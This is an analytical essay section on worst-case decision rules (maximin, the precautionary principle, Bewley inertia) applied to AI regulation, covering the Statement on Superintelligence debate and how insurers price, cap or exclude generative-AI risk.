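Worst-case rules can also rest on risk avoidance, which means giving more attention to worse outcomes even when their probabilities are precise. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk avoidance supports the precautionary principle better than ambiguity aversion does, and it describes versions of the principle that give the worst case extra weight while still considering other outcomes. If that is right, a regulator does not have to show that AI risks are unquantifiable before taking special care over the worst of them, because even an agreed probability of 5% would justify some extra caution.

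Sunstein also answers Friedman's claim that true uncertainty does not exist because people's choices always imply probabilities. He notes that an observer could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' decisions about cars and strange noises, but nobody would treat those probabilities as evidence of how dangerous the cars are.

Sunstein thinks the strongest objection to maximin is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities, such as 2% to 30% for a catastrophe, and some ranges are narrow. He grants this and replies only that exotic cases do arise and that we are living with some of them. Maximin therefore applies to few cases. AI catastrophe is not a clear example, because experts disagree enormously about its probability but very few would put it at 90%.

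### The price of avoiding the worst case

Sunstein proposes that officials ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what they would lose by avoiding it. He thinks they can often answer both questions without any probabilities. Suppose a technology's best outcome is $2 billion a year in net benefits and its worst is a loss of $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it, which would be unwise because the loss is bearable and the possible gain is two hundred times larger. If the worst outcome were mass death and the possible gain were small, a ban would be sensible. The method requires officials to judge roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, which is difficult when comparing lives with money.

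In the running example, asking the two questions distinguishes between the options better than maximin does. The safeguards save far more in the worst case than they cost. Moving from staged release to refusal improves the worst case by only a further $200 billion and costs $70 billion if the system turns out to be safe. This makes a strong case for the safeguards and a much weaker one for refusal. The choice still depends on probabilities, though, because choosing refusal implies that the probability of danger is above 26%.

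Sunstein's other argument is about budgets. Suppose a country faces twenty hazards that might be catastrophic, all with unknown probabilities, and twenty that are very bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90% chance of happening. Removing any one of them would be expensive. If the country follows maximin, it removes the possible catastrophes first, and it may run out of money before it deals with any of the likely harms. Sunstein thinks a society could make itself poor this way.

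This argument matters for AI because nobody knows how long the list of unquantified hazards is. The detailed catastrophe stories that Carpenter and colleagues want an agency to write would lengthen it, and each would add a hazard to be funded from the same budget. Maximin cannot rank hazards whose worst cases are equally bad. An authority that spends on AI safety because it cannot rule out extinction has to explain why it doesn't spend as much on every other possible cause of extinction that it cannot rule out.

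People seem to favour a compromise when choosing how to share out income. In experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, most participants wanted the highest average income, provided nobody fell below a minimum. Sunstein suggests a similar approach to precautions. In the running example, a regulator who would not accept any loss above $500 billion would rule out immediate release, then weigh staged release against refusal in the ordinary way.

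### Whether AI meets the conditions

Tokson argues that AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin, so he prefers meaningful regulation now to a flexible policy of waiting. He supported a modest measure, California's SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on frontier developers. The governor vetoed the bill later that month.

Tokson defends expert estimates of around 10%. If those estimates are good enough to act on, Rawls's condition that there be no reliable probabilities does not hold, and Tokson does not need maximin. At a 10% chance of danger, ordinary expected value already favours staged release in the running example. Maximin would go further and recommend refusal, but Tokson's support for a modest bill suggests he does not want that.

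Maximin requires that society care little about the gains it would lose through precaution, and this condition causes more trouble. Howell expects AI to bring great advances in human welfare, and so in effect denies that the condition holds. Sunstein agrees that removing AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Tokson himself allows that regulation would be unjustified if the uncertain benefits it blocked outweighed the uncertain harms. This concession is sensible, but it replaces maximin with a comparison of benefits and harms.

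A defender of maximin could answer that the condition applies to a particular measure, not the whole technology. Before a model's release, testing whether it can help people make biological weapons sacrifices very little benefit, even if AI as a whole is worth trillions. This seems right, but another of Gardiner's conditions, as Steel lists them, is that the precaution must assure society of avoiding the catastrophe. Testing and other measures that sacrifice little do not meet this condition, and a complete ban on dangerous systems, which might, would mean giving up much larger benefits.

 

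Howell's objection to risk-management rules also applies to maximin, since a regulator cannot choose the option with the least bad worst case without knowing what the worst cases are. Stephen Gibson and Winston Tang of Harvard Kennedy School see the near-existential danger as a reason to err on the side of caution, but they want policymakers to monitor developments and revisit their decisions as evidence arrives. Rawls did not need to provide for such revision, because the people in his thought experiment choose only once.

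### When every option could end in catastrophe

Many laws and treaties express worst-case reasoning through the precautionary principle, which has more than twenty definitions. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) ranks the main ones by strictness. In the weak version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong version, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, drops the reference to cost and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The strictest version forbids an activity until science shows that the damage will not occur.

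Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle are incoherent. They forbid any step that risks serious harm, but regulating and doing nothing can both carry such risks, so they rule out each option. Releasing a powerful AI system, for example, might lead to a catastrophe, while blocking it might delay a treatment or a defence against a pandemic, or leave the technology to a less careful government. A regulator following the principle could do neither. Steel calls this objection one half of a dilemma. The other half is that critics dismiss the weak version as something no reasonable person denies.

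Steel rejects several popular replies. One is to set a minimum standard of evidence, so that only well-supported dangers count. This does not help when the dangers of the precaution also meet the standard. Another is that each precaution belongs to a context, so that when a surgeon prescribes antibiotics to guard against infection, drug-resistant bacteria are a separate matter. Steel sees no justification for leaving a plausible and serious side effect out of the decision. A third is that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to prevent it. But a regulation is itself a government action, so this reasoning would count against regulating.

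Steel thinks the answer lies in proportionality, which means matching the response to the danger. A ban is only one of the available precautions. Treaties don't define proportionality precisely enough, and Steel's account requires that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to stop an AI system, it is also enough to stop a ban, because a ban could lead to catastrophe too. The regulator must then require stronger evidence, and that standard may support safeguards with minor side effects. This makes the principle usable, but how strict it is depends on the case.

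The same objection does not quite apply to maximin, because it compares worst cases and does not forbid them. If refusal in the running example could lose $300 billion because a careless competitor would fill the gap, the maximin choice would be staged release, which can lose only $200 billion. Maximin fails in a different way when every option has the same worst case. If extinction could follow from release, from staged release and from leaving the field to others, maximin treats all three as equal, however different the probabilities of extinction are.

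Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, made this charge mathematically. He took the principle to mean that an act with a lower chance of a fatal outcome is always preferable, and that two acts with equal chances are equally good. Suppose two release plans each have a 1% chance of catastrophe. The first has a 70% chance of a large benefit and a 29% chance of a small one, while the second has a 29% chance of the large benefit and a 70% chance of the small one. Under the principle the plans are equally good, yet anybody would prefer the first. The obvious fix is to let ordinary benefits break ties. Peterson's other theorem applies to the principle without the clause on equal chances. Even that version conflicts, roughly, with the idea that a large enough gain can justify a tiny increase in the chance of catastrophe.

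In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) objected that Peterson assumes too much, because the principle is meant for cases in which people cannot compare all the probabilities or put all the outcomes on one scale of value. Stewart (2025) then proved similar results without those assumptions in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, which includes whether to slow AI research among its examples. The conflict in the release plans, for instance, requires only a few comparisons of likelihood. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) found it hard to reconcile the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

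These results count against a rule that gives avoiding catastrophe absolute priority, though not against one that gives it a heavy but limited weight. Few governments could follow an absolute rule, since much of what they license slightly raises somebody's risk of death. Kaivanto draws a similar line between the weak principle, which allows officials to compare the harm of a mistaken ban with the harm of a mistaken approval, and the stricter versions, which treat safety as a value that nothing can outweigh.

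### The Statement on Superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025, comes close to the stricter versions. It asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so. The accompanying text describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement, as well as Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, and it later passed 71,000 signatures.

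The demand puts the burden of proof on developers, as the Wingspread version does, and doesn't mention cost. Its standard of proof is a consensus among scientists, which is less than certainty but more than most technologies have had to meet in advance. It also reverses Gardiner's test of realism, which asks whether a threat is credible before a government acts on it. Here the prohibition would stay until scientists broadly agreed that the threat was under control, and experts are now divided. The demand also requires public support, which concerns consent rather than danger, so the public could withhold it from a system that every scientist thought safe.

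Rawls's condition about gains is central to the dispute with critics. The institute holds that society can have most of the benefits of AI from tools that fall short of superintelligence, so it would give up little under the prohibition. Ball thinks any legal definition would cover systems that people want. He described a system that had largely solved mathematics, wrote better code than any person and sped up research in many sciences, without posing the dangers that worry the signatories. If he is right, society would give up a lot under the prohibition, and the argument from maximin loses much of its support.

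Ball also argues that the prohibition has its own worst case. He says researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe without building large parts of it, and that exempting approved researchers would create a monopoly, perhaps a global one run by governments, which could be dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, replies in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Ball leaves only two choices, a world authority with unchecked power or superintelligence as soon as it becomes possible, and that there are others. He reads the statement as an expression of shared opinion, and thinks detailed policies can come later. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, compares the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters did not first have to define "child" or "labour".

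In the debate with Ball, Tegmark went further and said that a law need not define superintelligence at all. Companies would show independent experts that their systems meet safety standards, as drug makers do. He cited nuclear reactors, whose designers must calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years. Reactor engineers can calculate this figure from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody can yet do the same for an AI system's chance of escaping control. Ball said that aircraft makers certify many specific parts and do not have to prove that a plane will never crash. He doubted that regulators could write an equivalent list for a system that can do almost anything. Until somebody can, requiring companies to demonstrate safety effectively bans such systems.

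Politicians have since proposed a stricter rule, with bills in both the United States and Britain, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, includes no condition for lifting the ban and defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. An article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), objected that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, which is the definition problem Ball had predicted. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

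The two kinds of prohibition have divided people who are worried about AI. Ball said he would have kept quiet about a plain declaration that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but the clause about proving safety troubled him because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the opposite view in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He opposes a permanent ban and prefers wording from Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, that would let developers build more powerful systems once they can "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they can control them. Marcus thinks this high bar gives companies a reason to do the safety research, whereas only another act of Congress could lift the permanent ban.

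## How insurers charge for ambiguity

A regulator who follows a worst-case rule usually either allows a system or forbids it. An insurer can also accept the danger and charge more for it, so outsiders can measure its caution by how much more it charges.

### What a premium pays for

A premium has three main parts. The first is the expected loss, which is the probability of a claim multiplied by its likely size. The second covers expenses, such as selling policies and settling claims. The third gives shareholders a return on capital, the money they leave in the company so that it can still pay claims in a bad year. They want this return because they could invest the money elsewhere.

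Ambiguity can raise a premium if the insurer uses a probability above its best estimate or holds more capital. For *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (1992), Hogarth and Kunreuther asked actuaries how they calculate premiums and read the profession's literature. They found three methods. The simplest is to multiply the expected loss by a factor above one. Another is to add a multiple of the standard deviation or variance of the losses, which measure how widely the losses could vary. The third is to set the premium just high enough to keep the chance of exhausting the insurer's reserves below a chosen limit. The literature offered little guidance on how large the factor or the multiple should be.

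### What actuaries and underwriters charge

Hogarth and Kunreuther then sent pricing questions to members of a North American actuarial society, and 469 replied. The actuaries imagined advising a computer maker on a one-year warranty for a component that costs $100 to repair. Some read that experts had tested the component and agreed on its chance of failure. Others received the same figure as their best estimate, but read that the experts disagreed and that they should not be at all confident in it. In some versions failures were random, and in others a manufacturing flaw meant that if one component failed, all would. The chance of failure was 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and the number of computers was 10,000 or 100,000.

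The table shows the expected loss as an average share of the actuaries' quoted price, so a lower figure means a higher price.

| | Failures independent | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on the probability | 85% | 60% |
| Probability ambiguous | 56% | 36% |

When the expected loss makes up 85% of the price, the price is about 1.2 times the expected loss. When it makes up 36%, the price is about 2.8 times the expected loss. Mark-ups were also larger for rare failures than for common ones. All six actuaries who refused to insure at all had the ambiguous version, and five of them had the version in which every computer fails together.

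Expected utility theory can explain some of this. An error in the estimate of an independent failure rate affects every policy at once, which makes total losses more variable and gives a risk-averse insurer reason to charge more. The theory can't explain the right-hand column, where all the computers fail together and the insurer faces a single yes-or-no event. If one expert says 10% and another says 30%, and the insurer trusts them equally, the theory treats the event like one with an agreed 20% chance. But the actuaries charged much more when the experts disagreed, as people who prefer Ellsberg's known urn would.

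The actuaries seem to have worked by rule of thumb. Seventy wrote down their reasoning, and almost all started from the expected loss. Thirty then gave a higher price without explaining the difference, and fifteen applied an explicit factor. One wrote "want 20% hedge" beside a price of 12 cents for an expected loss of 10 cents. Another multiplied by 1.25 when the probability was ambiguous and by 1.0 when it was not, but neither explained the size of the factor.

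Actuaries only recommend prices. Underwriters decide whether to sell the policy and for how much, and they often depend on reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, surveyed both groups. Underwriters at 43 companies priced several risks, including an underground tank that might leak toxic chemicals. The best estimate was a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, so the expected loss was $10,000. Their average prices were:

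| | Size of loss known | Size of loss uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on the probability | $17,500 | $24,400 |
| Probability ambiguous | $27,000 | $32,300 |

The reinsurers' prices followed much the same pattern but are weaker evidence, because only 9% of the reinsurers replied. The interviews by Kunreuther and colleagues are more useful for thinking about AI. Reinsurers said they would probably cover a risk on which experts disagreed, but at a higher price. They tended to decline at any price when they suspected they were missing information that could matter. An insurer of AI systems has both worries, because experts disagree about the dangers and the customer usually knows more about the system than the insurer does.

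Margins can also compound. An actuary may add one, an underwriter who doesn't know this may add another, and a reinsurer may add a third. If each raises the price by 25%, the final price is 95% above the expected loss. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that actuaries and underwriters tell their firms what margins they have added, which would take little effort.

In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) compared two kinds of ambiguity, vague estimates and conflicting ones. They asked 80 people at US insurance companies, most of them actuaries, to price cover for 1,000 homes against flood, hurricane or fire, with a claim of $100,000 for each damaged home. Two modelling firms either both gave a probability of 1%, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one giving 0.5% and the other 2%. When the firms agreed on 1%, the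 average premium was $1,281. It was 25% higher when both gave the range and 30% higher when they disagreed, but the difference between those two increases was not statistically significant. For fire, insurers charged about 8% less when the firms disagreed than when both gave the range.

Insurers may dislike ambiguity less than these mark-ups suggest. The ordinary average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which gives an expected loss of $1,250, compared with $1,000 for the agreed 1%. Average premiums exceeded these expected losses by 28% when the firms agreed, 28% when they were vague and 33% when they conflicted. Cabantous and colleagues made a similar check and still found a clear effect, but they used $1,125 as the ordinary average instead of $1,250. Median premiums do support their finding. They equalled the expected loss when the firms agreed, but exceeded it by 20% when the firms were vague and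 by 54% when they conflicted. Insurers probably do charge for ambiguity, but the size of the charge depends heavily on how one measures it.

All of these prices came from questionnaires, with no money at stake and no competitor offering a lower price. Hogarth and Kunreuther expect ambiguity to matter less in markets where professionals make the same decision repeatedly and learn quickly from the results. Insurers of AI have had little chance to do that, so the experiments may be a better guide to AI insurance than to car insurance.

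Even an insurer that doesn't dislike ambiguity has a reason to add a margin. Hogarth and Kunreuther describe the "winner's curse", in which customers go to the cheapest insurer, which is likely to be the one that has underestimated the danger the most. The more the estimates vary, the larger that mistake tends to be, and the more each insurer needs to add to protect itself. This fits Al-Najjar and Weinstein's view that people often avoid unknown odds because they are suspicious of the other parties to a bet.

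### How capital rules raise the price

Dietz and Walker (2016), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, model an insurer that only wants to maximise profit but has to keep its probability of ruin below a fixed limit. Regulators impose limits of this kind, for example through the European Union's Solvency II directive, and managers may impose their own. The price of a new policy is then

price = L + y × (Z_after − Z_before),

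where L is the expected loss plus expenses, y is the yearly cost of capital, and the two Z terms are the capital that the insurer must hold with and without the policy.

When models of a danger give different probabilities of ruin, someone has to choose how to combine them. Dietz and Walker give a weight w to the most pessimistic model and 1 − w to the most optimistic, much as alpha-maxmin does with expected values. Ambiguity raises the capital the insurer needs, and therefore the price, if w is above one half. It has no effect at one half and lowers the price below that. So an insurer whose owners and staff are indifferent to ambiguity may still charge for it, but only because a regulator or manager chose a w above one half.

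An example shows how large each effect can be. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each of which pays $1 million if the customer's AI system fails, and each system has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The expected loss is $10 million a year, or $10,000 a policy. Expenses are $2,000 a policy, shareholders want a 10% return on capital, and the rule requires the insurer to be able to pay every claim in 99.5% of years.

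If failures are independent, the standard deviation of the yearly bill is about $3.1 million, and $19 million is enough to satisfy the rule. Premiums cover the expected bill of $10 million, and shareholders supply the other $9 million, which adds $900 to the price of each policy. If the models' estimates of the failure rate instead range from 0.5% to 1.5%, the insurer needs $12 million under the optimistic model and $26 million under the pessimistic one. With w at one half, it holds the average, again $19 million. With w at 1, it holds $26 million, and each policy costs $700 more.

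A shared AI model has a far larger effect. If all 1,000 customers depend on the same one, the insurer has a 1% chance of having to pay $1 billion, and it must have the full amount available to satisfy the rule.

| How the 1,000 systems fail | Money needed to satisfy the rule | Cost of capital per policy | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, at a known rate of 1% | $19 million | $900 | $12,900 |
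| Independently, with capital set by the pessimistic model | $26 million | $1,600 | $13,600 |
| In three equal groups, each sharing a model | $333 million | $32,300 | $44,300 |
| All together | $1 billion | $99,000 | $111,000 |

Few customers would pay $111,000 for $1 million of cover against a 1% risk. The real market is probably closest to the third row, because a few companies supply most of the underlying models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply them for more than 80% of AI deployments. The example treats the AI policies as the insurer's entire business. A large insurer with many unrelated policies would need less extra capital to cover them, and the price depends on that extra capital.

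Ambiguity matters much more when the shared fault is rare. If the insurer is sure the chance of the fault is 0.4% a year, this rule requires no extra capital for it, since the insurer could pay every claim in 99.6% of years. Each policy would cost about $6,000. If the pessimistic model's estimate is 0.6% and w is 1, the insurer needs the full $1 billion and the price rises above $100,000. It would take centuries of claims to tell 0.4% from 0.6%. The rule also does not account for the size of the shortfall in years when the insurer could not pay every claim.

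### Whether generative AI is insurable

Insurers have long judged new kinds of risk by nine criteria, named after Baruch Berliner, who set them out in 1982.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance and mostly independently |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive the worst event |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate |
| Loss frequency | There are enough cases to estimate a rate |
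| Information | The insurer can tell careful customers from careless ones |
| Premium | The price covers the insurer's costs and customers can afford it |
| Cover limits | Customers find the maximum payment acceptable |
| Public policy | The cover is compatible with society's values |
| Law | The law permits the cover |

In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied these criteria to generative AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the technology failed outright on maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information. The paper counts five other criteria under strain in one passage and six in another. Insurers sometimes cover risks that fail a criterion, and have sold policies for satellites and earthquakes despite ambiguous probabilities, but they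 usually charge higher prices or set lower limits.

The information problem is that insurers cannot see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the safeguards they describe exist. This leads to adverse selection, in which the customers most likely to claim are the most eager to buy, and moral hazard, in which customers take less care once they have cover. Suppose the developer in the running example wants $1 billion of cover against its system turning out to be dangerous. The probability is between 1% and 20%, so the expected loss is between $10 million and $200 million. An insurer that prices by the worst probability will charge at least $200 million. A developer with private evidence that the probability is close to 1% would pay at least twenty times its expected loss, so it will probably go without cover, and the developers who still want to buy will tend to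 be those with reason to think their systems are more dangerous.

CSIS considers information the most fundamental failure and expects that fixing it would make the others easier to repair. That seems right for loss frequency, since better information about customers would also produce better records of what goes wrong. It is less convincing for the maximum loss. An insurer that could inspect every customer would learn how many depended on the same model and could limit the policies it sold to that group, but a fault in the model would still affect every customer in the group.

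### The cover on sale

Some insurers sell AI cover anyway, mostly with low limits. In June 2026 the specialist insurer CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, evaluated an AI tool that screens mortgages and now insures its performance. Beazley, another specialist insurer, requires customers to answer structured questions about how they govern their use of AI before covering them. CSIS puts the highest limits in this market at $25 million to $50 million per customer, while the claims in current AI lawsuits run into billions.

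Munich Re's policy covers a case with relatively little ambiguity, because an insurer that evaluates one tool doing one job can estimate how often it makes mistakes, much as the experts in Hogarth and Kunreuther's warranty example did with the component. A customer's own answers to questions about governance are weaker evidence. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, according to Trout and colleagues. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous AI agents.

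CSIS also lists Armilla AI, Testudo Global and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) among the early specialists, and says they are following the path of cyber insurance, which took about twenty years to mature. Testudo has compiled data on lawsuits, which show that the cumulative number of US cases about generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. These records help underwriters who have few claims to study, but they don't show how often plaintiffs win or how much an insurer would pay.

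Trout works for AIUC, which has an interest in selling this cover, but the many contributors to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* include people from established insurers, universities and AI companies. Because claims records for AI go out of date quickly, Trout and colleagues want underwriters to use performance test scores when setting the price. Underwriters would also consider a system's safeguards, how well the customer's staff understand AI, and any audit against a recognised standard. They could require "red teaming", in which testers attack the system to find its weaknesses, and "chaos testing", in which testers deliberately break parts of it to see whether the rest keeps working. Checks would continue after the sale, with help from the companies that supply the models.

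If the industry builds all this together, Trout and colleagues expect cover with limits in the billions by 2030. Their precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. The precedent is encouraging for ordinary failures, because testing can show how often a particular product goes wrong. It is less helpful for a fault in a model that thousands of customers share, because a good score for each customer's system is weak evidence that the model has no such fault.

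The companies that build the models also struggle to find enough cover. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of insurance, and Anthropic has agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement out of its own funds. For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues propose dedicated arrangements, including government support and a mutual insurer owned by the developers. For ordinary policies, they advise insurers to exclude losses shared by many policyholders that are currently uninsurable, such as those caused by a failure at the company that supplies the underlying model.

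## Refusing to transact: insurers' AI exclusions

Many insurers have gone beyond excluding shared losses and asked US regulators for permission to stop covering generative AI under ordinary business policies altogether. The actuaries Hogarth and Kunreuther studied, by contrast, nearly always named a price when the odds were unclear, even if it was high. Two economic theories describe how unclear odds can prevent a deal. James Dow and Sérgio Werlang found that a trader may neither buy nor sell over a range of prices. Truman Bewley proposed that people keep their present position unless a change looks better under every probability they cannot rule out.

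### Prices at which nobody trades

Suppose a contract pays $1 million if a particular AI system fails within a year, and a trader knows only that the chance of failure is between 1% and 5%. Selling the contract amounts to insuring the system. A trader who follows maxmin expected utility assumes the worst probability for each trade, which is 5% when selling and 1% when buying. They won't sell for less than $50,000 or buy for more than $10,000, the expected payouts at those probabilities. At any price in between, they don't trade.

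*Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio* (Dow and Werlang, 1992) gives this result for a trader who starts with safe wealth. If the trader had a single probability, such as 3%, and didn't mind risk, only a price of exactly $30,000 would leave them with no reason to trade. In the 1988 working paper behind the article, Dow and Werlang also showed that the range widens as aversion to uncertainty grows. A wider set of probabilities also widens the range. If the trader could not exclude a 20% chance of failure, it would run from $10,000 to $200,000.

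They use weights that need not add up to one. In the example, the trader gives failure a weight of 1% and success a weight of 95%, the lowest probability of each. The missing 4%, multiplied by $1 million, is the $40,000 gap between the two prices. Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009), in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, proved that the result holds for any trader who is averse or indifferent to risk and whose weights on an event and its opposite never add up to more than one. They also extended it to someone who takes on another person's losses, as an insurer does. The lowest premium such an insurer accepts is the expected loss at the least favourable probability, $50,000 here.

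So the theory predicts an expensive policy more readily than no policy. The insurer in the example would sell at $60,000. It would refuse at every realistic price only if it could rule out almost no probability of failure, however high, because nobody pays close to $1 million for $1 million of cover. Unlike Dow and Werlang's trader, a company that runs the AI system already bears the chance of failure. If it also follows maxmin, it values the cover at its own worst probability and will pay at least $50,000, or more if an uninsured loss would harm it further. The two sides can then agree on a price.

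The gap also depends on the maxmin treatment of ambiguity. Under the smooth model, a trader whose average estimate is 3% would sell some small share of the contract at any price above three cents per dollar of cover, however much they disliked ambiguity.

### Staying with whatever is in place

Bewley's theory can explain why the customer holds back too. Ordinary theory assumes that a person can rank any two options. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002), which first circulated in 1986, drops this assumption. In Bewley's theory, a person prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher under every probability in the set the person considers. If neither option meets this test, the person cannot compare them. Because this leaves many choices open, Bewley added an assumption of inertia, that people take up a new alternative only if they prefer it to their present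 position.

Suppose an uninsured failure would do a customer $3 million of damage by forcing it to close part of its business, and $1 million of cover would prevent this. At a 3% chance of failure, the cover would be worth $90,000 to the customer and would cost the insurer $30,000, so both could gain. Under Bewley's rule, though, the customer buys only if the cover is worth the price even at a 1% chance, so it pays at most $30,000. The insurer, which now sells nothing, wants at least $50,000, so they do not trade.

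Bewley suggested that this behaviour might explain why many insurance markets don't exist, and noted that people who follow maxmin would be very likely to buy insurance. His theory also changes the case for government action, because no price would leave both sides better off under every probability. *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets* (Rigotti and Shannon, 2005) extended the theory to whole markets of such traders.

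In the running example, the result depends on what has already happened to the AI system:

| Present position | Range 1% to 20% | Range 1% to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Not released | Move to staged release | No change |
| Released without safeguards | No change | No change |
| Staged release | No change | No change |

If the developer has not released the system, the answers are the same as under maxmin. Staged release is better than refusal at every probability in the narrow range but not at every probability in the wide range, so with the wide range the system stays unreleased.

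The two rules give different answers if the system is already on the market. Withdrawing it would give up $89 billion if the chance of danger is 1%, so the rule blocks withdrawal. It also blocks adding safeguards, which would cost $21.7 billion at that probability. This holds in both ranges, although at the middle of the wide range staged release is worth about $140 billion more than immediate release. A regulator following the rule would therefore keep a new system off the market, but would leave the same system on the market without safeguards if it had already been released.

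Under maxmin, the decision depends on the highest probability of harm that nobody can exclude, but under Bewley's rule, once the system has been released, it depends on the lowest. A regulator following Bewley's rule could therefore require safeguards only after excluding every probability below about 3.6%, and could withdraw the system only after excluding every probability below about 9.1%. A developer could block either step with one credible expert who put the probability at 1%.

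It is also not always obvious what counts as the present position. In one version of the theory, Bewley defined it as whatever the person was planning before the new alternative appeared. By that definition, a developer that had always intended to launch in March could, in January, treat the launch as its present position, and a regulator's request for safeguards would be the change that needs justifying.

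Bewley treated inertia as an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it. He gave two practical points in its favour. It stops people from paying for a series of swaps that brings them back to where they began, and it saves them from constantly revising their plans. These are decent reasons for an individual, but weak reasons for an authority to leave a possibly dangerous product on sale. Without inertia, the theory would let the authority choose any of the three options in the wide range.

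### What insurers have excluded

Until recently, most business policies covered AI losses by default because their wording did not mention AI. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI", according to Lyons (2026) in *Arising Out of AI?*. In late 2025, large US insurers including AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley asked state regulators for permission to end this default cover. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that incorporate it. CSIS points out that a defendant could then lose its cover merely because a plaintiff mentions AI in a complaint. In its filing, AIG described generative AI as a "wide-ranging technology" and expected claims to increase, but said it had no current plans to use the exclusion.

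The exclusions spread through standard forms. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the policy wording that most US insurers build on. Its optional forms for commercial general liability, the basic policy that pays when a business injures somebody or damages their property, took effect in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's descriptions of the three main ones:

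| Form | Losses excluded when they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and finished work |

The definition of generative AI in CG 40 47 covers any machine-learning model trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and computer code. The words "arising out of" widen the exclusion further. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI for a single cost estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If the estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the claim. In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions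 for AI agents, which act with little supervision.

The Information reported that by April 2026 state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists Florida, Connecticut and Maryland as the states with the most approvals. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed in 2026. Rosanes reports the most recent tally, in which the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state filing records up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in the middle of 2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force.

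These are records of filings, not of policies issued, and one national insurer can account for dozens of them. The headline of a later article by Rosanes, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, therefore goes beyond the evidence. CSIS notes that no institution has a national picture of the resulting gaps in cover. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on coverage disputes, told Jergler that nobody will know how widely insurers use the forms until policies come up for renewal.

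Some insurers still cover AI losses but cap what they will pay. In cyber and professional liability policies, the cap may be a small fraction of the policy's overall limit. A Geneva Association table from October 2025 sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight types of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, it marks 13 as available, nine as limited and 90 as excluded. This probably exaggerates the gap in coverage, since many combinations pair a risk with a policy that was never meant for it, and a company needs only one of its policies to cover a given loss.

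UK insurers seem to be taking a different approach. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reported in October 2026 that some were replacing implied cover with explicit cover in their main commercial policies, while US insurers stayed with exclusions. Lloyd's of London set a precedent from 2019, when it began requiring its insurers to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses. This led to some new exclusions but removed doubt about whether policies covered those losses.

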